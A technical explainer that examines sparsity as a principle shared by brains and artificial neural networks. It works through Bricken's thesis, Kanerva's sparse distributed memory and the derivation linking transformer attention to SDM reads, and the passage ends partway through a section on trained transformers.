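# Sparsity as a unifying principle across biological and artificial neural computation

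## The claim that sparse activity links brains and artificial networks

Brains and artificial neural networks both represent information as patterns of activity across many simple units. In a brain, the units are neurons, cells that signal by firing electrical impulses. In an artificial network, they are numbers computed from other numbers. Activity is sparse when only a small fraction of the units are active for any one input. The review *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) cites reports of sparse activity in brain areas for vision, hearing, smell, touch, movement and memory. Engineers have built sparse activity into some artificial networks, hoping to save computation or resist noise.

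Trenton Bricken makes the most explicit case that sparse activity links brains and artificial networks in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), a Harvard doctoral thesis. Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, calls sparsity "a unifying principle for intelligent systems". As an example of a sparse representation, Bricken imagines a brain that encodes an image of a lion using 10 out of 10,000 neurons.

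The thesis has four chapters:

- The first is about attention, the operation with which a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) gathers information from other parts of a text. Under certain conditions attention approximates the read operation of sparse distributed memory (SDM), a model of human memory that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. SDM in turn resembles the wiring of the cerebellum, a region that holds about 80% of the brain's neurons.
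- The second borrows further details from the cerebellum to build a network that forgets less of its old tasks as it learns new ones.
- The third shows that adding random noise to the training data makes networks sparse.
- The fourth introduces sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild another network's activity from a few active units, and uses them to find understandable features inside a language model.

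In the work on forgetting, the designers impose sparsity, while in the work on noise it appears without a rule that requires it. The sparse autoencoder is added to a language model whose own activity Bricken describes as dense. Bricken and three co-authors also open *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, the paper behind the third chapter, by calling sparse activity a hallmark that distinguishes biological networks from artificial ones. It would therefore be wrong to claim that artificial networks are already sparse throughout, as brains are supposed to be. One can defend the narrower claim that some successful parts of artificial networks already work sparsely, and that others improve or become easier to read when someone makes them sparse.

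Bricken credits sparsity with four benefits that could explain why it appears in both brains and artificial networks. The first is efficiency, since silent neurons use less energy and artificial networks can save computation and memory. The second is robustness, because a sparse code spreads information over several units, so losing one does little harm. The third is flexibility, meaning room to encode many different patterns and learn new ones. The fourth is interpretability. According to Bricken, individual units in a sparse code correspond to meaningful concepts because only a few objects or concepts matter in the world at any moment.

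### Earlier versions of the idea

Most of these ideas predate the thesis that sparsity unifies biological and artificial computation. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible "with the minimum number of active neurons". On this view, perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each representing an event about as complex as the meaning of a word.

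Sparse coding limits the number of active neurons rather than the total number. *Redundancy reduction revisited* (Barlow, 2001) reconsidered an even earlier hypothesis, that the senses compress their messages by exploiting statistical regularities, and concluded that it had put too much emphasis on using few neurons. The two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, while the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area for vision) has about a billion neurons, so the brain evidently does not keep neuron numbers to a minimum. Barlow's revised argument starts from the need to learn how often events occur. If each input activates a large share of the neurons, no neuron fires only for the event of interest, and any count of that event also includes occurrences of others. Reliable counts need codes in which different events share few active neurons, and such codes need many neurons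 in total.

David Field's *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (1994) connected sparseness to the statistics of natural scenes. Across 55 calibrated scenes, the responses of a model visual code were sparsest when its bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Kanerva had worked on memory and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

Researchers at the company Numenta based a theory of the neocortex on Kanerva's geometry. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) analyzes how reliably a system can tell sparse patterns apart. *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2016) explains that a representation is sparse because few neurons are active, and distributed because the whole set of active neurons, not any one of them, determines what it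 represents. *How Can We Be So Dense?* (Ahmad and Scheinkman, 2019) applies the idea to artificial networks. In tests on handwritten digits and spoken commands, its sparse networks withstood noise much better than dense ones at competitive accuracy. Bricken extends this work mainly to transformers and the interpretation of language models.

### Vectors, networks and transformers

If a population has *n* units, a list of *n* numbers describes its activity at one moment. That list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in *n*-dimensional space.

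The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (1, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 1), it is 1×2 + 0×1 + 2×1 = 4. When every entry is either 0 or 1, the dot product counts the units that are active in both patterns. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only direction matters. The vectors in this example have lengths √5 and √6, so their cosine similarity is 4/√30, or about 0.73. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

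A network with one hidden layer turns an input vector *x* into an output vector *y* in two steps:

$$h = f(Wx + b), \qquad y = Vh + c$$

Each hidden unit takes the dot product of the input with its own row of weights in *W*, adds a bias from *b*, and applies the function *f* to produce its activity. A common choice of *f*, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden activities plus another bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs suit the task. With a ReLU, counting the nonzero entries of *h* measures the network's activation sparsity.

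A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. Attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers, which are networks with one hidden layer that process each token separately. Each layer adds its results to the token's vector, which researchers call the residual stream. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Bricken compared this vector to a boat on a river that takes on extra passengers from side streams.

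Attention works by matching. The layer computes a query vector *q* for the current token, and a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ* for each token that it can draw on. It then averages the values, giving each one the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta\, q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, q \cdot k_j}}$$

This formula is the softmax function, and its coefficient β sets how sharply attention concentrates on the best matches. If three keys have dot products of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 with the query, their weights at β = 1 are about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. At β = 10, the best match gets 0.98 and the other two share the remaining 0.02.

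### Five things that researchers call sparse

Much of the difficulty in judging Bricken's claim is that "sparsity" has more than one meaning. Population sparsity, the sense in Bricken's definition, means that few units are active for a given input, whereas lifetime sparsity means that a given unit is active for few inputs. The table shows four units (rows) responding to five inputs (columns), with 1 for active and 0 for silent.

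| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Share of inputs that activate the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Unit B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Unit C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Unit D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Share of units active | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% | |

Units B, C and D are rarely active, but they all fire together in response to input 5, which activates the entire population. Inputs 1 to 4 each activate only unit A. Because unit A responds to every input, it carries no information about which one is present.

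The averages do agree. Both the rows and the columns average 40%, because both count the same eight ones among twenty cells. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, points out that this must hold for units that are simply on or off. It fails for many measures of graded activity, as Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, explain. One widely used measure, which *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* applies in both directions, is

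$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \sum_i \left(r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}$$

where the *r* values are firing rates, either of one unit across *n* inputs (lifetime) or of *n* units for one input (population). *S* runs from 0 for equal rates to 1 when a single rate is nonzero. Now let unit A fire ten times a second for every input, and B, C and D once a second for every input. Each unit has a lifetime sparseness of 0, since it responds to everything alike. The population sparseness is about 0.79 for every input.

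For a long time, experimenters could record from only a few neurons at once, so they measured how selective single cells were and inferred how sparse the population was. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports simultaneous recordings from awake macaques in which single-cell selectivity and population sparseness had comparable values, both indicating very sparse activity. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, however, describes coding in the visual cortex as distributed rather than strongly sparse.

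Connections can be sparse too, when each unit receives input from only a few others. Ahmad and Hawkins model a segment of a dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals. Each segment has 20 to 300 synapses (contacts with other cells), out of thousands it could have formed. Sparse connections do not guarantee sparse activity, because a unit with only three inputs can still fire continually.

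Attention can be sparse in the number of stored items that receive substantial weight. At β = 10 in the example above, one item receives most of the weight. But a softmax never gives an item a weight of exactly zero, and every entry of the output vector may be active. Attention is sparse in Bricken's sense only if each stored item, or each location where a memory keeps it, counts as a unit.

Finally, Kanerva's "sparse" describes how few of the possible addresses are occupied. Addresses of 1,000 binary digits allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. Any physical memory can occupy only a tiny fraction of them, so its storage units are thinly scattered through the space. The addresses themselves need not be sparse, and a typical one has about half its digits set to 1. Bricken's introduction quotes a dictionary definition of sparsity, "something thinly dispersed or scattered",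 which fits Kanerva's storage units better than it fits the ten neurons for the lion.

### How many patterns a code can distinguish

The usual argument for population sparsity is that it is a good compromise. Consider 100 units that are either on or off. A local code, which gives each item its own unit, can distinguish 100 items. If exactly *w* units are active for every item, there are "100 choose *w*" possible patterns, which is the number of ways to pick *w* units out of 100.

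| Code | Active units | Distinguishable patterns | Active units that two random patterns share, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per item | 1 | 100 | 0 for different items |
| Sparse | 5 | about 75 million | 0.25 |
| Sparse | 10 | about 17 trillion | 1 |
| Dense | 50 | about 10²⁹ | 25 |

If any number of units can be active, there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Földiák argues that this extra capacity is largely unnecessary, because no animal meets anything like that many situations. The overlap in the last column is a problem for dense codes because learning about one pattern changes the response to all the patterns that share its units. A local code avoids this interference, but it cannot generalise, since nothing learned about one item carries over to a similar one. Sparse codes let similar items overlap and keep most others apart. They also allow an associative memory, which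 retrieves a stored item from a related or damaged cue, to hold far more pairs than dense codes do.

These comparisons support Bricken's claim about flexibility better than the one about robustness. If robustness comes from many units sharing the information, a dense code should be more robust, and Földiák's comparison rates dense codes higher for fault tolerance, though sparse codes can do better when units are very unreliable. A stronger argument for robustness is that sparse patterns are rarely mistaken for one another, but this depends on more than sparsity. Ahmad and Hawkins take 1,024 units with 4 active and accept a match when 2 of the 4 agree. A random pattern then passes about once in 14,600 tries. With 20 active units and 10 required to agree, it passes less than once in 10¹³. Both codes tolerate 50% noise, but the second is far safer despite being less sparse, with 2% of its units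 active instead of 0.4%. The large space and the number of active units together make chance agreement improbable. Ahmad and Scheinkman's result likewise holds only if the number of dimensions is high enough.

Interpretability also requires more than sparsity. Földiák imagines one code that assigns each item a small random set of units, and another in which each unit stands for a property of the item. Both can be equally sparse, but an active unit indicates something about the item's properties only in the second.

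### What a shared computational principle could mean

Bricken's introduction answers the familiar objection that minds and machines probably work very differently, as birds and planes do, by pointing out that birds and planes have a lot in common apart from their materials. Both use wings and control surfaces, and both rely on the same mechanics of lift, thrust and drag. The comparison is fair, but it mixes three kinds of similarity: the equations that describe flight, the layout of the parts, and the goal of staying in the air. The claim that brains and artificial networks share a computational basis could likewise mean that they share equations, a layout or a goal.

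On the strictest reading, brains and artificial networks compute the same equation, either exactly or within a measured error. The link between attention and sparse distributed memory (SDM) is a claim of this kind. A derivation can establish it, but only under assumptions that trained networks may not satisfy. A shared equation doesn't imply shared wiring, since a graphics chip and living tissue can compute the same sum.

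The claim can also mean that brains and artificial networks have the same circuit layout, with corresponding parts connected in the same order. In the cerebellum, a very large number of small granule cells recode incoming signals, and Purkinje cells sum the results through modifiable synapses. Supporters of the link match these cells to parts of Kanerva's sparse distributed memory. Bricken also told Patel that the cerebellum has something like a residual stream, because its inputs reach their destination both directly and through the cerebellar circuit. Anatomy and recordings can test such matches, but a matching layout is weak evidence about function because synaptic strengths determine what a circuit computes.

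The loosest reading is that both systems optimise the same goal, such as preserving as much information as possible with as little activity as possible. Sparse autoencoders and the classic models of visual coding both make this trade-off. Engineers specify an artificial network's goal, but researchers have to infer a brain's goal from the outcome. This is difficult because saving energy, resisting noise and making learning easy all favour few active neurons. Bricken suspects that resisting noise is the underlying reason and saving energy is an added benefit.

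Which reading holds matters in practice. If the two sides share an equation, a result proved for the memory model also applies to attention, to the extent that the approximation is good. If they share only a goal, their solutions may be alike where the goal constrains them and differ everywhere else, and a discovery about the brain would not tell an engineer which circuit to build. Each of Bricken's links therefore needs to be judged against all three readings and on the sense of "sparse" it relies on.

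## How sparse distributed memory stores and retrieves patterns

Sparse distributed memory (SDM) is a memory design that retrieves stored items from imperfect cues. In ordinary computer memory, a program needs an item's exact address to retrieve it. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, give the example of recognising a familiar face in poor light, where the image differs from every earlier one. Finding the stored item nearest to a noisy cue is called the best-match problem, and Kanerva (1988) set out to solve it in *Sparse distributed memory*. A computer could compare the cue with every stored item in turn, but the search would take longer as the memory filled. SDM instead adds its items together in shared storage and recovers them by majority vote.

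### Distances between long random patterns

In Kanerva's model, each item is a long string of bits. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. For two random strings of *n* bits, each position differs with probability one half, so the distance behaves like the number of heads in *n* coin tosses. Its mean is *n*/2 and its standard deviation is √(*n*/4), or 500 and about 15.8 for 1,000 bits. About 99.7% of all 1,000-bit strings therefore lie between 453 and 547 bits from any given string.

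Noisy cues are usable because most strings differ from any given string in about half their bits. If noise flips 200 of an item's 1,000 bits, the cue is still 200 bits from the original and about 500 from everything unrelated. The chance that a random string falls within 200 bits of the cue is less than 1 in 10⁸⁰. With 10-bit strings and the same 20% noise, the cue is 2 bits from the original, and one random string in 18 is that close to the cue. Longer strings therefore tolerate noise better, and Kanerva (1993), in *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, recommends using more than 100 bits.

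### Writing and reading

Since no one could build a storage unit for every possible address, Kanerva uses only a random sample of addresses, called hard locations. Each hard location has a fixed address and a row of counters, one for each bit position in a stored word, which all start at zero.

Writing a word at some address takes three steps:

1. Compute the Hamming distance from that address to every hard location.
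2. Activate all the locations within a fixed distance, the radius.
3. In each active location, add 1 to the counter wherever the word has a 1, and subtract 1 wherever it has a 0.

Reading starts with the same two steps, using the cue as the address. The memory then adds up the counters of the active locations, position by position, and returns a 1 where the sum is positive and a 0 elsewhere.

A six-bit example shows the arithmetic, though six bits are far too few for the geometry above to hold. The memory has four hard locations and a radius of 2. It stores two words, P = 110100 and Q = 001110, using each word as its own address. It is then read with the cue 111100, which is P with its third bit wrong.

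| Hard location | Distance from P | Distance from Q | Counters after both writes | Distance from the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110110 | 1 | 3 | +1 +1 −1 +1 −1 −1 | 2 (active) |
| 100100 | 1 | 3 | +1 +1 −1 +1 −1 −1 | 2 (active) |
| 011100 | 2 | 2 | 0 0 0 +2 0 −2 | 1 (active) |
| 001111 | 5 | 1 | −1 −1 +1 +1 +1 −1 | 4 |

The sums over the three active locations are +2, +2, −2, +4, −2 and −4, which give 110100. The read corrects the wrong bit, even though the third location holds a blend of both words, because the active locations hold three copies of P and only one of Q.

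A sparse distributed memory can retrieve a clean pattern from a noisy version if each pattern is stored at its own address. It can also recall a sequence if each pattern is stored at the address of the one before it. Rogers (1988), in *Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory*, stored 256-bit pictures of Roman numerals as a sequence and started from a "III" with 35% of its bits corrupted. The memory returned a "IV" with about 16% noise, and reading with that "IV" returned a clean "V". The memory also averages noisy copies of the same pattern. When Kanerva stored nine copies of a circle, each with 20% noise, and read with a tenth noisy copy, the result was cleaner than any of the stored copies.

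### The standard case

Kanerva's 1988 example has 1,000-bit addresses, a million hard locations and a radius of 451. The share of locations that respond to an address follows from the distances above. A radius of 451 is 49 bits below the mean, or 3.1 standard deviations. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*, then

$$p \approx \Phi\left(\frac{451 - 500}{15.8}\right) = \Phi(-3.1) \approx 0.001$$

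About 1,000 of the million locations respond, or one in a thousand. The radius has to be large because, by the same approximation, even the nearest of a million random locations is typically about 424 bits away. A radius much smaller than that would usually contain no locations.

Patterns near the cue get more votes because they share more active locations with it. An address activates the locations in a sphere around it, and a read collects copies of a stored word from the locations where the word's sphere and the cue's sphere intersect. This overlap shrinks quickly at first as the cue moves away from the word's address. Nearly a fifth of the active locations lie exactly at the limit of 451 bits, so changing one bit of the address pushes about a tenth of them out of range. Beyond that, the overlap declines roughly exponentially, and the link to attention depends on this property.

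If the memory holds 10,000 random words, each location contains ten of them on average. An exact cue collects about 1,000 copies of its target and about one copy of each other word. Since the other words agree and disagree with the target at random, their contributions tend to cancel, leaving some noise. Jaeckel (1989), in *An Alternative Design for a Sparse Distributed Memory*, puts the variance of that noise at about *s* + 2(*T* − 1), where *s* is the number of locations the cue shares with the target and *T* is the number of stored words. For an exact cue, the signal is 1,000 and the standard deviation of the noise is 145, so errors are practically impossible.

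The next table shows how many of the 1,000 output bits a single read should get wrong, calculated from Jaeckel's formula and Kanerva's overlaps, which Jaeckel reprints.

| Wrong bits in the cue | Active locations shared with the target | Wrong bits expected after one read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 50 | 445 | 1 |
| 100 | 267 | 30 |
| 150 | 162 | 127 |
| 200 | 97 | 247 |
| 300 | 30 | 416 |
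| 500 | 1 | 497 |

### How much noise a cue can carry

If a read returns an output closer to the target than the cue was, that output can serve as the next cue. If the first cue has 150 wrong bits, repeated reading should reduce the errors to roughly 127, then 76, then 8, then none. If it has 200, repeated reading leads away from the target. Kanerva calls the break-even point the critical distance. Brogliato, Chada and Linhares (2014) report in *Sparse distributed memory* that he put it at 209 bits in the standard case with 10,000 stored words. The table implies a lower figure of about 165.

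The two figures differ because they rest on different assumptions about the noise. Brogliato and colleagues' simplified version of Kanerva's derivation treats the votes from other words as 10,000 independent coin tosses. But a competing word that shares three active locations with the cue contributes three identical votes, and such blocks cancel out less than independent votes do. Jaeckel's formula includes this effect, which doubles the variance. The tolerance is large either way, since the memory can recover a word when about one bit in six is wrong, or one in five by the original figure.

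Brogliato and colleagues also simulated the memory and found that six successive reads worked nearly as well as forty. Writing the target twice instead of once raised the critical distance sharply, and each further repetition helped less. They offer this as a model of expert memory, and the critical distance as a model of having a word on the tip of one's tongue, but their evidence comes only from simulations.

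They were puzzled that the critical distance in their simulations was already very small at 40,000 stored words, since Kanerva's estimate has it reaching zero just below 100,000. They suggest that some locations fill up faster than others. The doubled variance probably explains much of the difference. With Jaeckel's formula, a cue with a single wrong bit stops improving at about 41,000 stored words.

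### Capacity

For exact cues, Kanerva's 1993 chapter gives a general formula. With *M* locations, a share *p* of them active and *T* stored words, the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\frac{pM}{1 + pT\,(1 + p^2 M)}}$$

and the probability of recovering a bit correctly is Φ(ρ). The best choice of *p* is about (2*MT*)^(−1/3). For a million locations and 10,000 words this is 0.000368, so the later chapter uses a radius of 447, which activates about 445 locations. If one wrong bit in a thousand is acceptable, a million locations with a well-chosen radius hold about 96,000 words. At the original radius of 451, the same formula gives only about 52,000. Kanerva's practical advice is to store between 1% and 5% as many words as there are locations, which leaves room for noisy cues.

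Capacity grows with the number of locations, up to a limit. Chou, in *The Capacity of the Kanerva Associative Memory Is Exponential*, points out that strings of fixed length *n* leave room for only so many non-overlapping spheres of noisy cues. If the memory must correct a fraction δ of wrong bits, no associative memory can hold more than roughly 2 to the power *n*(1 − *h*(δ)) words, where *h*(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ). For δ = 0.1 and 1,000 bits, the exponent is about 531. Chou proved that SDM can match this rate of growth as *n* increases. However, the number of locations must also grow exponentially, so the result describes what the design could do in principle, not what a brain or a computer could build.

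### Where the model is sparse and where it is dense

The model is called "sparse" because few of the possible addresses are occupied, about one in 10²⁹⁵ in the standard case. The term would apply whatever share of the locations responded. Rogers explains that "distributed" means the memory stores each word in many locations.

The model's activity is also sparse, which is the kind of sparsity relevant to comparing it with neurons. If each hard location counts as a unit, any address activates about 0.1% of the units, and each unit responds to about 0.1% of random addresses.

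SDM turns a dense input of 1,000 bits into a sparse pattern over a million locations, and then back into a dense output. The stored words are as dense as the addresses, with about half their bits set to 1, so the model doesn't gain the extra capacity of sparse patterns. Each location compares all 1,000 bits of its address with the cue, and after 10,000 writes almost nine in ten of its counters are nonzero.

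According to Kanerva, the addressing step is meant to give different inputs activation patterns that overlap as little as possible. Sparse activity in the middle layer keeps this overlap small. With 0.1% of locations active, two random addresses share about 1 of their 1,000 active locations. If the radius were large enough to activate 1%, they would share about 100 of 10,000. The target would have ten times as many copies, but the noise would grow faster, and by the formula above, about 16% of the bits retrieved with an exact cue would be wrong. Too little activity also harms retrieval, because the signal from a few copies is too weak to overcome the noise.

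That argument holds for SDM's simple way of learning, which only adds words up. M. H. Hassoun designed a related memory in which about half the locations respond to each input. Kanerva notes that this design works poorly with addition but well with a method that solves for counter values that retrieve every stored word correctly. Sparse activation therefore suits a memory that must learn each item in one step, and is less necessary in a system that can correct its errors over many passes.

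SDM tolerates damage because it stores about a thousand copies of each word, each in a different hard location. If a tenth of the hard locations failed at random in the standard case with 10,000 words, the signal-to-noise ratio for an exact cue would fall only from 6.9 to about 6.7. Bricken credits sparse codes with this kind of robustness, but in SDM it comes from distributing each word over many units.

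### Jaeckel's designs and the comparison with Hopfield networks

In the basic model, every location must check every bit of the address. Jaeckel's selected-coordinate design removes this requirement. Each location checks only ten of the 1,000 bits, chosen at random, and becomes active if all ten match the values assigned to it. A random address matches each value half the time, so one location in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, becomes active. The counters work as in the basic model.

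Jaeckel's design performs better than the original with a hundredth of the input connections. Two addresses 50 bits apart share 583 active locations, compared with 445 in the original design, while two unrelated addresses share slightly fewer. At the same signal-to-noise ratio, Jaeckel's design can store 97% more words when the cue has 50 wrong bits, 85% more at 100 and 31% more at 200. *A Class of Designs for a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Jaeckel, 1989) then shows that the two designs are related through a series of intermediate ones.

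Another variant, the hyperplane design, is for sparse addresses, such as those with 100 ones among 1,000 bits. Each location checks three bits and responds only if all three are 1, which has a probability of about 0.1³, again one in a thousand. This version is the closest to the cerebellum, whose granule cells each receive only a few inputs. It also shows that sparse distributed memory does not need the exact sphere in Kanerva's model. In all of these designs, similar inputs activate many of the same locations, while dissimilar inputs share almost none.

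Keeler's *Capacity for Patterns and Sequences in Kanerva's SDM* compares SDM with the Hopfield network, the best-known associative memory of the time. In a Hopfield network, every unit connects to every other, and the network settles from a noisy starting state into a stored pattern. It has no middle layer, so the length of the patterns fixes its size. At an error rate of one bit in a thousand, it can store about one pattern for every ten bits of pattern length, or about 100 patterns of 1,000 bits. Adding hard locations to SDM raises its capacity without changing the patterns.

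This extra capacity requires more connections. Keeler calculated that both memories store the same amount of information per connection. A Hopfield network for 1,000-bit patterns has about a million connections, and an SDM with a million locations has a billion counters, so the SDM holds about a thousand times as many patterns. Expanding the input into a large, sparsely active layer makes the memory scalable but doesn't increase the information stored per connection.

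### Correlated data

These figures all assume random addresses and random words, but real data cluster. Two photographs of a street have far more in common than two random strings, and most possible strings do not depict anything. According to Kanerva, if the hard locations are spread evenly, many lie in empty regions and are never activated, while those near the clusters are activated so often that their contents turn into noise.

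Jaeckel's variance formula shows how severe this can be. An unrelated word shares one location with the target on average and adds about 2 to the variance. A word whose address is 200 bits from the target's shares 97 locations and adds 97 + 97², or about 9,500. If its content is unrelated to the target's, one such neighbour does as much harm as nearly 5,000 unrelated words. If the contents are also similar, the memory blends them, as it did with the noisy circles. Blending is useful when the words are versions of one thing, but it does harm by losing any differences that matter.

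Keeler's remedy is to draw the addresses of the hard locations from the same distribution as the data, and to adjust the radius at each read and write so that a constant number of locations respond. The earlier calculations then apply if the output words are random. If the distribution is unknown, the memory can learn it by moving the addresses of the winning locations slightly towards each input. Experiments that Kanerva reviews support matching the addresses to the data. In one, recognition of spoken digits improved greatly when addresses taken from spoken words replaced random ones, although a selected-coordinate design with three bits per location did better still. Other researchers kept random addresses and changed the activation rule, for example by giving each location its own radius.

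These repairs make the original model less simple. Kanerva's locations need no training and a single write stores a word, but a memory for real data must first fit its addresses or its activation rule to the data. Some versions also correct the counters over repeated passes, which Kanerva warns can overfit them to the training examples.

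## How transformer attention approximates the memory's read operation

Like attention, a read from sparse distributed memory (SDM) produces a weighted average, though its weights are implicit in the counters. Bricken and Pehlevan derived these weights and found that they fall with distance at nearly the same rate as attention's. The first step of their argument is exact on average, and the second is an approximation whose accuracy can be calculated.

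### Counting copies of each stored word

A read sums the counters of the active locations, and each counter is a sum over stored words. Reversing the order of the two sums turns the read into a weighted sum of the stored words. Each word's weight is the number of hard locations in the overlap of two spheres of radius *d*, one around the word's address and the other around the cue.

If the hard locations are spread evenly, that number is proportional to *I*(*v*), the count of all possible addresses in the overlap when the cue and the word's address differ in *v* bits. Dividing by the total removes the constant of proportionality:

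$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_\mu I(v_\mu)\, p_\mu}{\sum_\mu I(v_\mu)}$$

Here *p* with index μ is a stored word, and *v* with the same index is the distance from the cue to that word's address. SDM then rounds each entry of the output to 0 or 1.

To find *I*(*v*), take any address and compare it with the cue and the word. Among the *v* positions where those two disagree, suppose the address differs from the word in *i* and therefore from the cue in the other *v* − *i*. Among the remaining *n* − *v* positions, suppose it differs from both in *j*. It lies in both spheres if neither total exceeds *d*, so

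$$I(v) = \sum_{i=0}^{v}\binom{v}{i}\sum_{j=0}^{d-\max(i,\,v-i)}\binom{n-v}{j}$$

When *v* is greater than 2*d*, the inner sum has no terms and the overlap is zero.

In his Stanford CS25 lecture, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Bricken called these two summation methods the "neuron perspective" and the "pattern perspective." A transformer fits the pattern perspective. It keeps every key and value separately and computes each distance directly, so it has no equivalent of a hard location.

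### From overlap to softmax

Because the overlap declines roughly exponentially, at least at short distances, one can approximate it by *c*₁e^(−*c*₂*v*). Attention measures similarity with dot products, so the next step is to convert distances. If the keys and queries have length 1, their dot product is their cosine similarity, and a binary distance corresponds to it through

$$v = \frac{n}{2}\left(1 - \cos\theta\right)$$

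Identical strings have a cosine of 1, and strings that differ in half their bits have a cosine of 0. Substituting this into the exponential gives

$$I(v) \approx c_3\, e^{\beta\cos\theta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{c_2\, n}{2}$$

The constant *c*₃ cancels in the average, which leaves the softmax formula. The cue corresponds to the query, a word's address to its key, and the word itself to the value. The radius determines the softmax coefficient β. A smaller radius gives a larger β and sharper attention.

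Bricken and Pehlevan found β by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the overlap, using only distances below *d*. For a radius of 11 and 64 dimensions, the size of the vectors that each attention head compares in GPT-2, this gives a β of about 14.4. The table compares the exact overlap with the fitted exponential, both as a share of the overlap at distance zero.

| Wrong bits (of 64) | Cosine | Exact overlap | Fitted exponential |
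|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.0034 | 0.0032 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.00029 | 0.00054 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.000009 | 0.000088 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.000015 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.0000004 |

The exponential fits the true overlap well up to about 12 wrong bits. After that the overlap falls much faster than the exponential, and it is zero beyond 22 bits, twice the radius. Bricken and Pehlevan argue that this hardly matters because distant patterns get almost no weight from either function.

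That is right when the memory holds a close match to the cue, but less so otherwise. Suppose the memory holds 1,024 random patterns and the cue has 16 wrong bits. The target gets roughly 85% of the total weight with the exact overlaps, but only about 21% with the fitted softmax, because the tiny weights on the other 1,023 patterns add up. These unrelated patterns partly cancel one another, so retrieval can still succeed, but the two operations no longer return the same average.

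The paper also derives a direct formula for β, (*n* − 2*d*)²/4*n*, and reports "moderate success" with it. At a radius of 11 the formula gives 6.9, less than half the fitted value, because it omits several factors that also shrink with distance. The support for the exponential therefore comes mainly from the exact overlaps and the simulations.

### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that queries and keys have unit length. In a standard transformer they do not, so the dot product is the cosine multiplied by both lengths. A longer query sharpens attention for that token, which SDM could match by changing its radius between reads. A longer key scales that token's scores with every query, and a memory with a single radius has no equivalent.

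Trained models use the extra information in key lengths. In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lengths of keys between texts in small language models, leaving their directions unchanged. This raised prediction loss by 0.188 in a standard model, but by only 0.00012 in a model that normalises its queries and keys.

The second assumption is that binary strings and continuous vectors can be converted into each other. Strings can be converted to vectors, but Bricken and Pehlevan only assume that the reverse works approximately. The reverse conversion cannot always be exact. For three unit vectors in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120°, the formula in 64 dimensions puts neighbouring vectors 16 bits apart and the outer two 48 bits apart. But two strings that each differ from a third in 16 bits can differ from each other in at most 32.

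Bricken and Pehlevan also give a version of SDM that avoids this problem. It places neurons and patterns on the surface of a sphere and measures the overlap of two circular caps. That overlap also decays roughly exponentially but does not drop to zero at twice the radius.

The derivation also requires enough evenly spread neurons for the count in each overlap to be close to its average. Finally, the patterns must be random. This assumption doesn't affect the overlap formula, but it determines which radius works best, and the comparison with trained transformers depends on it.

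### Simulated retrieval

Bricken and Pehlevan ran eight versions of the memory on the same retrieval tasks, some using the exact overlaps and others using softmax with a fitted β. With 1,024 random patterns in 64 dimensions and up to 12 wrong bits, the versions' results nearly always agreed.

In 1,000 dimensions with a radius of 447, the versions that used exact overlaps outperformed the softmax fits once the cue had more than about 300 wrong bits. The paper does not fully explain this difference beyond the poorer fit at long distances. The heavier tail in the table above is a likely cause, since softmax gives unrelated patterns too much weight when the target's weight is small.

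Real images were harder to retrieve. On raw handwritten digits, both exact overlaps and softmax performed badly, and only the smallest radius had any success. Performance improved greatly after the researchers trained a projection that mapped the images to 64 dimensions and spread similar ones apart, although this carried over poorly to new images. In these experiments, the learned projection improved retrieval more than the choice between exact overlaps and softmax did. A transformer learns such projections for its queries and keys.

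### Coefficients in trained transformers

If attention works like a good SDM, trained models should choose values of β that correspond to useful radii. For 64 dimensions and 1,024 random patterns, Bricken and Pehlevan calculated three reference radii:

- 15 bits, which tolerates the most noise in the cue;
- 11 bits, which is the most reliable for an exact cue;
- 5 bits, which stores the most patterns.

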